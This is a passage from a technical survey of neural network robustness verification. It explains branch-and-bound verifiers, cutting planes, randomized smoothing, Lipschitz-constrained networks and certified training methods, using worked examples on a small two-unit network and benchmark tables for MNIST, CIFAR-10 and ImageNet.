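On the small convolutional network, at most five of the 1,000 images remain undecided. The barrier that Salman and colleagues found applies to a single relaxation of the whole perturbation set. β-CROWN relaxes each neuron separately, but the barrier does not limit it because branch and bound computes a new relaxation for each case. On the network with eight hidden layers, 176 images remain undecided, even though Wang and colleagues also used mixed-integer programming to tighten some of the network's l and u values.

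On an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, a semidefinite method proved 43.4% of 200 test images robust and took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% robust and took 21 seconds per image. The PGD attack showed that at most 76.5% could be robust.

### Cutting planes

A verifier can also close cases sooner by adding constraints that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some behaviours of the relaxation do not. These constraints are called cutting planes because they cut away part of the relaxation. For example, adding the inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ from the previous section to the two-unit network's relaxation raises the first bound from −0.5 to 0.5, so the verifier does not need to split.

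GCP-CROWN, from 2022, gives each cutting plane its own multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split. The cutting planes can come from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS, from 2024, derives them from cases that the verifier has already closed. Suppose it has proved that no counterexample exists with the first unit on and the second off. In terms of the binary variables, every remaining counterexample must satisfy

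a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0

This rules out a₁ = 1 with a₂ = 0 and allows the other three combinations. If the verifier can show that a few of a case's splits are enough to close it, the resulting constraint is stronger and can help in other parts of the tree.

According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, combines adjustable slopes, split multipliers and both kinds of cutting planes. For smaller networks, it also uses the mixed-integer encoding, with l and u from α-CROWN.

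### Why the worst case is often avoidable

A network with 300 ReLUs has about 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations. In practice, many units are stable within a small perturbation set, so a verifier need not split on them. In the largest MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, only 312 of the 48,064 ReLUs were possibly unstable for an average image.

Even 312 unstable units would be far too many if the verifier had to split them all, but one split often makes other units stable. Katz and colleagues frequently found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, all the rest were stable. A verifier can also settle a case while many units are still unstable. The network with 4,804 ReLUs had about 121 unstable units per image at radius 0.1, yet the mixed-integer solver examined only about two cases per image on average.

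Training affects verification time more than network size does. When Tjeng and colleagues trained the same 4,804-ReLU architecture adversarially, it had 546 unstable units per image instead of 121, and the average time rose from 3.5 to 136 seconds. A network with only 500 ReLUs, trained with a semidefinite bound, took 312 seconds. About 298 of its units were unstable, and the solver timed out so often that it could only place the network's robust accuracy between 69.19% and 85.64%.

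The size of the true margin also affects how hard a property is to verify. Bunel and colleagues found that properties were much harder to settle when they were only just true or only just false. In the two-unit network, for example, a constant above 3 would make the first linear bound positive, and the verifier would not need to split. With a constant between 2 and 3, the network is still robust, but the proof needs three leaves.

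### Choosing the next split

The order of the splits can greatly change the size of the tree. A common method estimates how much each split would raise the bound and chooses the best. Filtered smart branching takes longer to choose each split because it first computes fast bounds for a few of the most promising ones. On the CIFAR-10 network above, it reduced β-CROWN's average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and roughly halved the total time.

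*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) chooses each split by looking at where the last bound failed. Its method, DRG-BaB, finds the point where the linear lower bound is smallest and runs the real network on it. If the real margin is negative, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise the relaxation is too loose there, and the method looks for the unit that contributes most to the gap and splits it.

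That unit may not be the one with the widest range. In one of their examples, unit A ranges from −2 to 18 and unit B from −4 to 4, and both have the same influence on the output. At the point where the bound failed, the upper line is 1 above the ReLU for A, whose sum is 8, and 2 above it for B, whose sum is 0. Splitting B therefore removes the larger error, although A's range is more than twice as wide.

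In the two-unit network, the first linear bound, 0.5 − x₁, is lowest at every point on the edge x₁ = 1. DRG-BaB breaks the tie by choosing (1, −1), where the first unit's upper line is too high by 1 and the second unit's is exact. It would therefore split the first unit, as in the proof above. Li and colleagues report that DRG-BaB produces smaller trees and runs faster on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks than established ways of choosing splits.

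A verifier can also skip computing some of the bounds. The bound usually rises with each split along a branch of the tree, so Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, make several splits at once and then search for the point at which the bound becomes positive. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems.

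### Bounding the margin from both sides

Branch and bound usually focuses on the lower bound and leaves the upper bound to an attack such as PGD. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve both. It uses β-CROWN for the lower bound. For the upper bound, it describes each ReLU exactly by requiring h and h − z, the same two numbers as in the doubly non-negative relaxation, to be non-negative and have a product of zero. A nonlinear optimiser then searches for the smallest margin. It may stop at a local minimum, but any solution that satisfies the constraints corresponds to a real input, so its margin is a valid upper bound. The solution also shows which units are on or off near the worst point, which E-Globe uses to choose the next split.

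In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these upper bounds were much tighter than PGD's. E-Globe stops when the lower bound is positive, when the upper bound is negative, or when the two are closer than a chosen tolerance. If the bounds are within that tolerance but on opposite sides of zero, robustness remains undecided, and Li and colleagues classify the method as formally incomplete. Even then, we know that the smallest margin is close to zero, which we would not learn from an ordinary timeout.

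### Splitting for global robustness

To verify global robustness, a verifier has to consider two copies of every unit, one for each of two nearby inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on the sign of the difference between the two copies of a unit rather than on the state of either copy. On 817 problems, including some with ACAS Xu and image networks, their method solved more in less time than splitting individual units did. But the method is incomplete, because knowing the sign of a difference does not make either ReLU linear, so some error can remain even after every difference has been split.

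## How do randomized smoothing and Lipschitz bounds certify a network?

Relaxations and branch and bound follow the perturbation set through the network unit by unit, so they need more computation as the network grows. Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz methods each need only one number that describes the network's behaviour near the input. Randomized smoothing uses the share of noisy copies of the input that receive the same label, while Lipschitz methods use a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Both usually measure input changes by ℓ2 (straight-line) distance.

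### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, adds random noise to each, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ at every pixel.

Suppose the base classifier gives label A to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier then answers A everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

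R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. It is 0 at p = 0.5 and 2.33 at p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

Suppose an attacker moves x by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know only that the base classifier outputs A on a share p of the old cloud, so we have to assume that its other outputs lie where they help the attacker most, at the far end of the cloud in the direction of δ. In this worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the two labels at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. If the attacker moves x by less than that, more than half of the new cloud is still on A's side. At exactly that distance, the vote is tied.

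The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can have any size or architecture. R is also the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote share alone. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change larger than R, there is a base classifier with the same vote share whose smoothed version would give a different answer.

With noise of σ = 0.5 around (0, 0), the two-unit network with the constant 2.5 still classifies about 99.4% of the noisy copies as A, which gives a radius of 1.245. The nearest point where the network itself changes its answer is (1.25, 0). The radius is close to the distance to that point because the boundary near it is a straight line, like the one in the proof.

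The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. With p = 0.99, the base classifier may mislabel one noisy copy in a hundred, and some of those copies could be very close to x. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier therefore has to deploy it too.

### Estimating the vote share

Nobody can compute p exactly for a realistic network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

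1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive the candidate label. (Reusing the first 100 would favour the label that had happened to win.)
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being above the true value.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

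In the example with σ = 0.25, a lower limit of 0.99 requires about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies to receive label A.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), who develop a rival method in *LipNeXt*, argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. They also argue that lowering it takes many more samples, but this is often overstated. In the example, cutting the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% with the same 100,000 samples shrinks the radius by only about 1%.

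Large radii are harder to certify by sampling. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower limit for p is only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. With α = 0.001, this caps the radius at about 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000.

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Inside the certified radius, an attacker cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer but can still make the program abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

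Some recent methods try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrates its predictions statistically. Guarantees from this kind of calibration usually hold on average over inputs like those used to calibrate, which is weaker than a guarantee for each input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network. It reports much higher certified accuracy in almost a tenth of the time. However, the theorem needs a true lower limit for p, so the resulting radius is an estimate unless the approximation error is also bounded.

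### Training the base classifier

Smoothing works poorly on a classifier trained only on clean images, because noisy copies look nothing like its training data. An ordinary ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of just 4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, according to *Denoised Smoothing* (2020). Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images and reached 49%. (For scale, an attacker with a radius of 1.0 can change one colour value by the full brightness range, or 1,000 of them by 8/255 each.)

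A larger σ adds more noise, which allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for radius 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, while their best for radius 3.0 used σ = 1 and classified 44% correctly.

Adversarial training can also improve the base classifier, but the attack has to target the vote over noisy copies. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) average the network's output probabilities over a few noisy copies of the input and use PGD to find a perturbed input that lowers the average for the correct class. They then train on noisy copies of that perturbed input. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates, because it prepares the network for attacks on single images, not for noise.

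A weak attack during this training could lower the certified accuracy but could not make a certificate false, because the sampling procedure checks the finished classifier regardless of how it was trained.

Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier. It places a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier. The theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* used specially trained denoisers to raise the 4% figure given above to between 31% and 33%.

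Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a public diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Diffusion models generate an image in many small denoising steps, but the researchers used only one, which was faster and made the classifier more accurate. They suspected that further steps only destroy information about the original image, because each one adds a little new noise. Without any retraining, the diffusion model and classifier together reached 71.1% at radius 0.5.

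Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues achieved the best ImageNet results from 2025 in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They noticed that the denoiser estimates some of the noise incorrectly and returns images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They search for noise that makes this error as harmful as possible, then train the classifier on the denoised images.

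| Base classifier on ImageNet | Certified at 0.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 19% | 12% |
| Trained against attacks on the vote (Salman and colleagues) | 56% | 28% | 20% |
| Diffusion denoiser and ordinary classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier trained on its errors (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 40% | 29% |

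The last row is uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so sampling error alone is about 9 points either way at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images and a larger classifier, so a fairer comparison is with Hedayatnia and colleagues' own run of Carlini and colleagues' method, with the classifier fine-tuned on randomly noised and denoised images. That run reached 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3.0. The 6-point gain over it at radius 0.5 could partly be due to chance.

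Part of the increase from 56% to 71.1% also comes from data. The methods with diffusion models use large networks trained on more images than the networks in earlier methods.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Most of the verifiers in earlier sections certify ℓ∞ sets, in which every pixel may change by up to ε. Gaussian smoothing is badly suited to these. If the vote share is all we know about the base classifier, the set it certifies is exactly an ℓ2 ball. To cover an ℓ∞ set with d coordinates, the ball has to reach the set's corners, which lie at a distance of

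ε · √d

This matters even in two dimensions. The corners of the two-unit network's square are 1.41 from the centre, but the network's answer changes at some points only 1.25 away. So no ℓ2 certificate can cover the square, although the network is robust on all of it.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 0.43 to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2/255. Using smoothing and some fine-tuning, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Melis and colleagues proved a similar 65.08% at 2/255 for a ReLU network trained with interval bounds, though the smoothed classifier benefited from pretraining on a much larger image collection. At 8/255 the required ℓ2 radius rises to 1.74, and Salman and colleagues' best result at 1.75 was 25%.

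ImageNet pictures at the usual resolution have 150,528 coordinates, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about a third of one 8-bit brightness step (1/255). Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Since the certified ℓ2 radius is capped at 3.8σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 1.6, which is more than the whole brightness range. Higher resolution offsets some of the loss, since Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture stays recognisable under more noise.

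### Bounding how fast the margin can fall

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than L · r. If the margin has this property, then

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L · ‖x′ − x‖

and the answer cannot change within a distance of m(x)/L. Smoothing is a special case. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) works like a margin that is zero when the vote is tied, and adding the noise guarantees that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ. Dividing one by the other gives σ · Φ⁻¹(p) again.

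For an ordinary network, the simplest way to find a constant is to bound how much each layer can magnify a change and multiply the results. In the two-unit network, a change of size ε in ℓ∞ can change each hidden unit by at most 2ε. The margin subtracts both units, which can double the change again. The product is 4, so on the square with radius 1 the bound is

m(x) ≥ 2.5 − 4 = −1.5

The true Lipschitz constant is 2, because wherever the margin is differentiable, the absolute values of its gradient's two components add up to either 0 or 2. Using this constant gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 on the margin, which is the exact minimum.

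The product gives the same −1.5 as interval bound propagation because both methods assume that the two hidden units can change by their maximum together. This error multiplies across the layers of a deep network. If the bound were twice as large as it should be at each of ten layers, the product would be about 1,000 times too large.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also small. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

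### The CLEVER score

Computing the true Lipschitz constant near an input is intractable for general networks, so in 2018 Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed a robustness score, CLEVER, based on an estimate of it. They measure the size of the margin's gradient at many random points near the input, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to estimate the largest gradient in the region. The score is the margin divided by that estimate. It works on large networks and does not depend on any particular attack.

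Ian Goodfellow objected the same year that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound and so does not guarantee one. He showed that gradient masking, which makes attacks fail, also makes CLEVER overestimate the change needed to fool a network. For example, thermometer encoding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER would measure a slope of zero even if a jump in the encoding changes the label.

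Such an estimate can be wrong for the two-unit network even without masking. The network's steepest slope has an ℓ2 length of 2, but only in the quarter of the square where both hidden units are on. Elsewhere the length is at most √2. If the sampled points all missed that quarter, the largest sampled slope would give a radius of 2.5/√2, or 1.77, when the true radius is 1.25. A few dozen samples would almost certainly include a point in that quarter, but in a large network the steepest region could be far smaller.

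Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it uses them to estimate a proportion, and a confidence limit for a proportion is valid for any base classifier. There is no such limit for a maximum, because a function can be arbitrarily steep between the sampled points.

### Networks built to have a constant of 1

Another way to get a reliable constant is to build it into the network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the ℓ2 constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU and most other activation functions already have a constant of 1.

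The product of the layers' constants is most accurate when the matrices are orthogonal, meaning they preserve the length of every vector. The first layer of the two-unit network comes close, because it stretches every vector by exactly √2. The output layer can stretch a vector by up to another factor of √2, and the product, 2, is the network's true constant in ℓ2.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways of keeping W orthogonal during training. The first adds a penalty to the loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. This brings W close to orthogonal but does not guarantee that W is exactly orthogonal. The second computes W from an unrestricted matrix θ by a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. The third changes the training step so that W stays orthogonal after each update.

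With a constant of 1 for the scores as a whole, the certified ℓ2 radius is

m(x) / √2

The factor √2 appears because the correct class's score can fall while another rises. One run of the network produces both the prediction and the certificate. The certificate is deterministic, but rounding can make it false, as Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

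Such a network cannot enlarge its margins just by scaling up its weights, so it has to be trained for large margins directly. One common loss subtracts √2 · ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. The loss is then low only if the correct class's original score exceeds every other score by more than an attacker could remove.

Until recently, these networks performed poorly on large datasets, and making the networks bigger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal with the modified training step. It replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels with learned weights, with an operation that shifts some values to neighbouring positions. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length exactly. Hu and colleagues trained versions with up to two billion parameters.

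Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra images from a diffusion model, had a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). It classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly. Smoothing does about as well at small radii and better at larger ones. The fine-tuned classifier of Carlini and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 79.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5.

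The difference is much larger on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter networks reached 41.2% at a radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at 1.0, where an earlier network of this type had reached 14.2%. Smoothing did much better at 1.0. Noise training alone had reached 37% in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3%. Smoothing probably does better because its base network has no Lipschitz limit, which restricts what a network can learn and applies even in parts of the input space where no real image lies.

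The restriction also rules out standard transformers, the architecture behind most large models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the output's rate of change can increase without limit as the input grows, and no Lipschitz constant exists. Researchers have designed attention layers that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified in this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing works with transformers, and Carlini and colleagues included them among the classifiers they placed behind their denoiser on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

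## How does the way a network is trained change what can be verified?

Adversarial training produces networks that withstand strong attacks on many images, but a verifier can often prove robustness for almost none of those images. De Palma compared pairs of networks, one from adversarial training and one from certified training, in which the loss includes a computed bound on the worst case. Both networks in each pair had the same seven-layer architecture, and the same branch-and-bound verifier spent up to 600 seconds on each image.

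| Data and radius | Training | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Certified | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
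| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | Certified | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

(TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. The last column covers only the first 500 test images, which is why one of its figures is slightly above the accuracy under attack.)

At a perturbation size of 2/255, the adversarially trained network did better under attack, but its robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. The other network's robust accuracy is between about 64% and 71%.

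Adversarially trained networks are harder to verify than networks trained with certified methods, but ordinarily trained networks can be harder still. In an early experiment by Carlini, Katz and colleagues, the verifier Reluplex finished far fewer cases on the ordinary network than on the adversarially trained one.

### Why adversarially trained networks are hard to verify

Training affects verification partly by changing the number of unstable units, which are on for some inputs in the perturbation set and off for others. In Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST experiments, adversarial training left more than four times as many unstable units as training with a linear bound. Adversarial training does not directly penalize unstable units, because its loss depends on the network's scores only at the one point that PGD returns.

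The other cause is that bounds can become very loose as they pass through the network. The two-unit network shows how this can happen without any difference in robustness. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Now take a second network with a single hidden unit and the margin

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(2x₁)

Both networks have a margin of 2.5 at the centre of the square and a smallest margin of 0.5 within it, so they are equally robust there. For the second network, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives exactly 0.5. For the first it gives −1.5, because it adds two maximums that never occur at the same input. If PGD finds the worst point, both networks have the same loss, so adversarial training does not favour the one that is easy to verify.

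### Sparse weights and stable units

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, modified adversarial training to produce networks that are faster to verify. They started with sparsity, meaning that many weights equal zero. An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, which pushes many weights towards zero, and pruning then removes the smallest ones. This leaves fewer variables in the verifier's equations. It should also narrow the intervals, since their width depends on the absolute weights.

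The table shows the effect on an MNIST network at radius 0.1, using Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. Each row adds one step to the row above.

| Training | Unaltered images | Proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| With the ℓ1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| With small weights pruned | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| With ReLUs pruned | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

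The first row is based on 100 images with a limit of one hour each, and the others on 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes each. The first network did far worse despite the longer time limit.

The next step was to penalise unstable units directly. If a unit's pre-activation lies between l and u, the product l·u is negative exactly when the unit is unstable. Xiao and colleagues added this term to the loss for each unit:

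−tanh(1 + l·u)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the term is close to 1 for a clearly unstable unit and close to −1 for a clearly stable one. Each hidden unit in the two-unit network has l = −2 and u = 2, so its term is 0.995. Adding 3 to a unit's bias would change its limits to 1 and 5 and lower the term to almost −1. The limits l and u come from interval arithmetic, which can count a stable unit as unstable but never the reverse, so the penalty covers every unstable unit.

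With this penalty, verification became another 4 to 13 times faster. At radius 0.1, the verifier proved 94.33% of MNIST test images robust in about half a second each. On CIFAR-10, it proved 45.93% robust at radius 2/255 and 20.27% at 8/255, which Xiao and colleagues believed to be the first meaningful results from an exact verifier on that dataset. Later methods do much better on CIFAR-10 by including a bound on the margin itself in the loss.

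### Training on a bound

An attack gives a loss that is too low, and a relaxation gives one that is too high:

attack loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ bound loss

To compute the bound loss, the training program finds a lower bound on the correct class's margin over each wrong class and uses these bounds in the cross-entropy in place of the actual margins. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−b)), where b is the lower bound on the margin.

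For the two-unit network, whose true worst-case loss is 0.47, the possible values are:

| How the loss is computed | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, stuck where both units are off | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| PGD, successful | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Linear bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.70 |

The second network, with its single hidden unit, has an IBP loss of only 0.47. Training on the IBP loss therefore strongly favours it, although the two networks are equally robust.

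A bound loss below log 2 (about 0.69) on a training image proves that the network is robust on that image. The proof doesn't cover test images, so the developer still has to run a verifier on those.

### From linear bounds to intervals

In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained networks using a linear bound. As Maleki and Adibi describe it, the method uses the dual of the linear program for the relaxed network. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid bound, so a bound can be computed in a single backward pass without a solver. The training loss is the cross-entropy of that bound. The computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units, but a later version used random projections to make the growth linear.

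Sven Gowal and colleagues switched to IBP in the same year. According to Kaulen and colleagues, their loss is

κ · (loss on the unaltered image) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss)

Training starts with κ = 1 and a radius of 0. Over hundreds of passes through the data, κ falls to 0 while the radius rises to its final value.

The slow start is necessary because the intervals in an untrained network are very wide. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The terms in its sum mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about as large as one of the inputs. But IBP adds the absolute weights, so the unit's interval is ten times as wide as those of its inputs. Even if the ReLU then halves the width, six such layers multiply it by more than 10,000. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues introduced smaller starting weights and a penalty that keeps the intervals from growing, which allowed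 much shorter schedules. Most later methods use both techniques.

CROWN-IBP, from 2020, is a compromise between the two kinds of bound. It computes l and u for the hidden units with IBP, then makes one backward linear pass from the output. During training, it gradually moves from this bound to the plain IBP bound:

β · (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound)

The cross-entropy of this mixture replaces the IBP loss in Gowal and colleagues' formula.

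### Mixing bounds with attacks

Training a network to minimize an upper bound on its loss over all allowed perturbations makes it easy to verify but much less accurate on unperturbed inputs. More recent methods therefore train on a loss between this upper bound and the loss found by an adversarial attack.

SABR (Mark Müller and colleagues, 2023) applies IBP to a small box around a point found by an attack, instead of to the whole perturbation set. It first moves the point inwards until a box of radius τ around it fits inside the set, then uses the IBP loss on that box. In the two-unit network, suppose PGD finds (1, 1) and τ is 0.2, so the box is centred on (0.8, 0.8). In this box h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at most 0.4, so the bound on the margin is 0.1, and the loss is 0.64 instead of 1.70.

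TAPS, also from 2023, splits the network in two. It uses IBP to find a box that contains every output of the first part, then uses PGD to search that box for the point that gives the second part the highest loss. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. (They don't in the two-unit network, because the part after the hidden layer is linear, so PGD finds the worst corner of the box exactly and the bound is −1.5 again.) A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box.

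MTL-IBP, from 2024, simply averages the two losses:

(1 − α) · (attack loss) + α · (IBP loss)

MTL-IBP is adversarial training when α = 0 and pure IBP training when α = 1. A similar method, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss. With α = ½, the two-unit network has an MTL-IBP loss of 1.09 and a CC-IBP loss of 0.97.

The best α, the weight on the bound, depends heavily on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used 0.5 at 8/255 and 0.004 at 2/255. Even with a weight of 0.004, a verifier can prove over 60% of images robust, while it can hardly verify a network trained without the bound.

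With SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, a low training loss no longer proves robustness, because the loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. This doesn't affect the final certificates, which come from a sound verifier run on the finished network.

### The paradox of tight relaxations

Melis and colleagues report that methods that train on tighter relaxations have usually done worse than IBP, which uses the loosest relaxation. This is surprising because a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss. They cite two explanations.

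Nikola Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem to optimisation. Tighter relaxations tend to give a loss that jumps or bends sharply as the weights change, which makes it hard to minimise by gradient descent. CROWN's choice of lower line can cause such a jump. Suppose a unit's pre-activation z runs from −2 to slightly more than 2. CROWN then uses z as the lower line, so its lower bound on the unit's output is −2. If the upper end is slightly less than 2, the lower line is 0 and so is the bound. A tiny change in a weight can therefore move the bound by 2, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases.

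Yuhao Mao and colleagues (2024) found that IBP training, unlike other training methods, improves "propagation tightness", a measure of how closely the intervals match the network's true range of outputs. The two small networks illustrate a possible reason. A perfectly tight bound would give both a loss of 0.47, so training would not favour the one that is easier to verify. IBP gives them losses of 1.70 and 0.47, so training favours the second, which is easier to verify. Loose bounds are a drawback when judging a finished network, but they can help during training because they penalise networks that are hard to analyse.

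Poor tuning may account for part of the paradox. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned both methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94% and IBP 55.99%. CROWN-IBP was also about 7 points more accurate on unaltered images. At that radius, the settings that gave high certified accuracy kept more of the linear bound until the end of training. At 8/255, the best settings switched almost completely to IBP, and CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was about a point lower than IBP's. So the paradox holds at the larger radius but not at the smaller one, at least for this partly linear bound.

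### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The teacher is accurate and resists attacks but is hard to verify. The aim is to train a student network that keeps these strengths but is easier to verify.

De Palma's CC-DIST, from February, trains a student network with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty on the outputs of its last hidden layer. The penalty uses a range of these outputs that mixes attacked values with IBP intervals, and it grows as that range moves away from the teacher network's outputs for the unaltered image.

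AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a comparison of probabilities:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on attacked x) + α · (IBP loss)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Ordinary cross-entropy never quite reaches its minimum, because a larger margin always lowers it. The KL term reaches its minimum when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives one class 80% and another 10%, for example, the student's scores for them should differ by log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, because ever-larger margins no longer lower it.

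The next table gives accuracy on unaltered images followed by certified accuracy. The first five rows come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that retrained the older methods in a single library, and the last two from the methods' own papers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 26.77%, 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 48.25%, 32.59% | 28.44%, 22.14% |
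| SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% | 52.71%, 35.34% | 30.58%, 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05%, 64.21% | 49.96%, 35.25% | 30.63%, 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 35.97%, 27.73% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55%, 64.60% | 55.13%, 35.52% | 43.78%, 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

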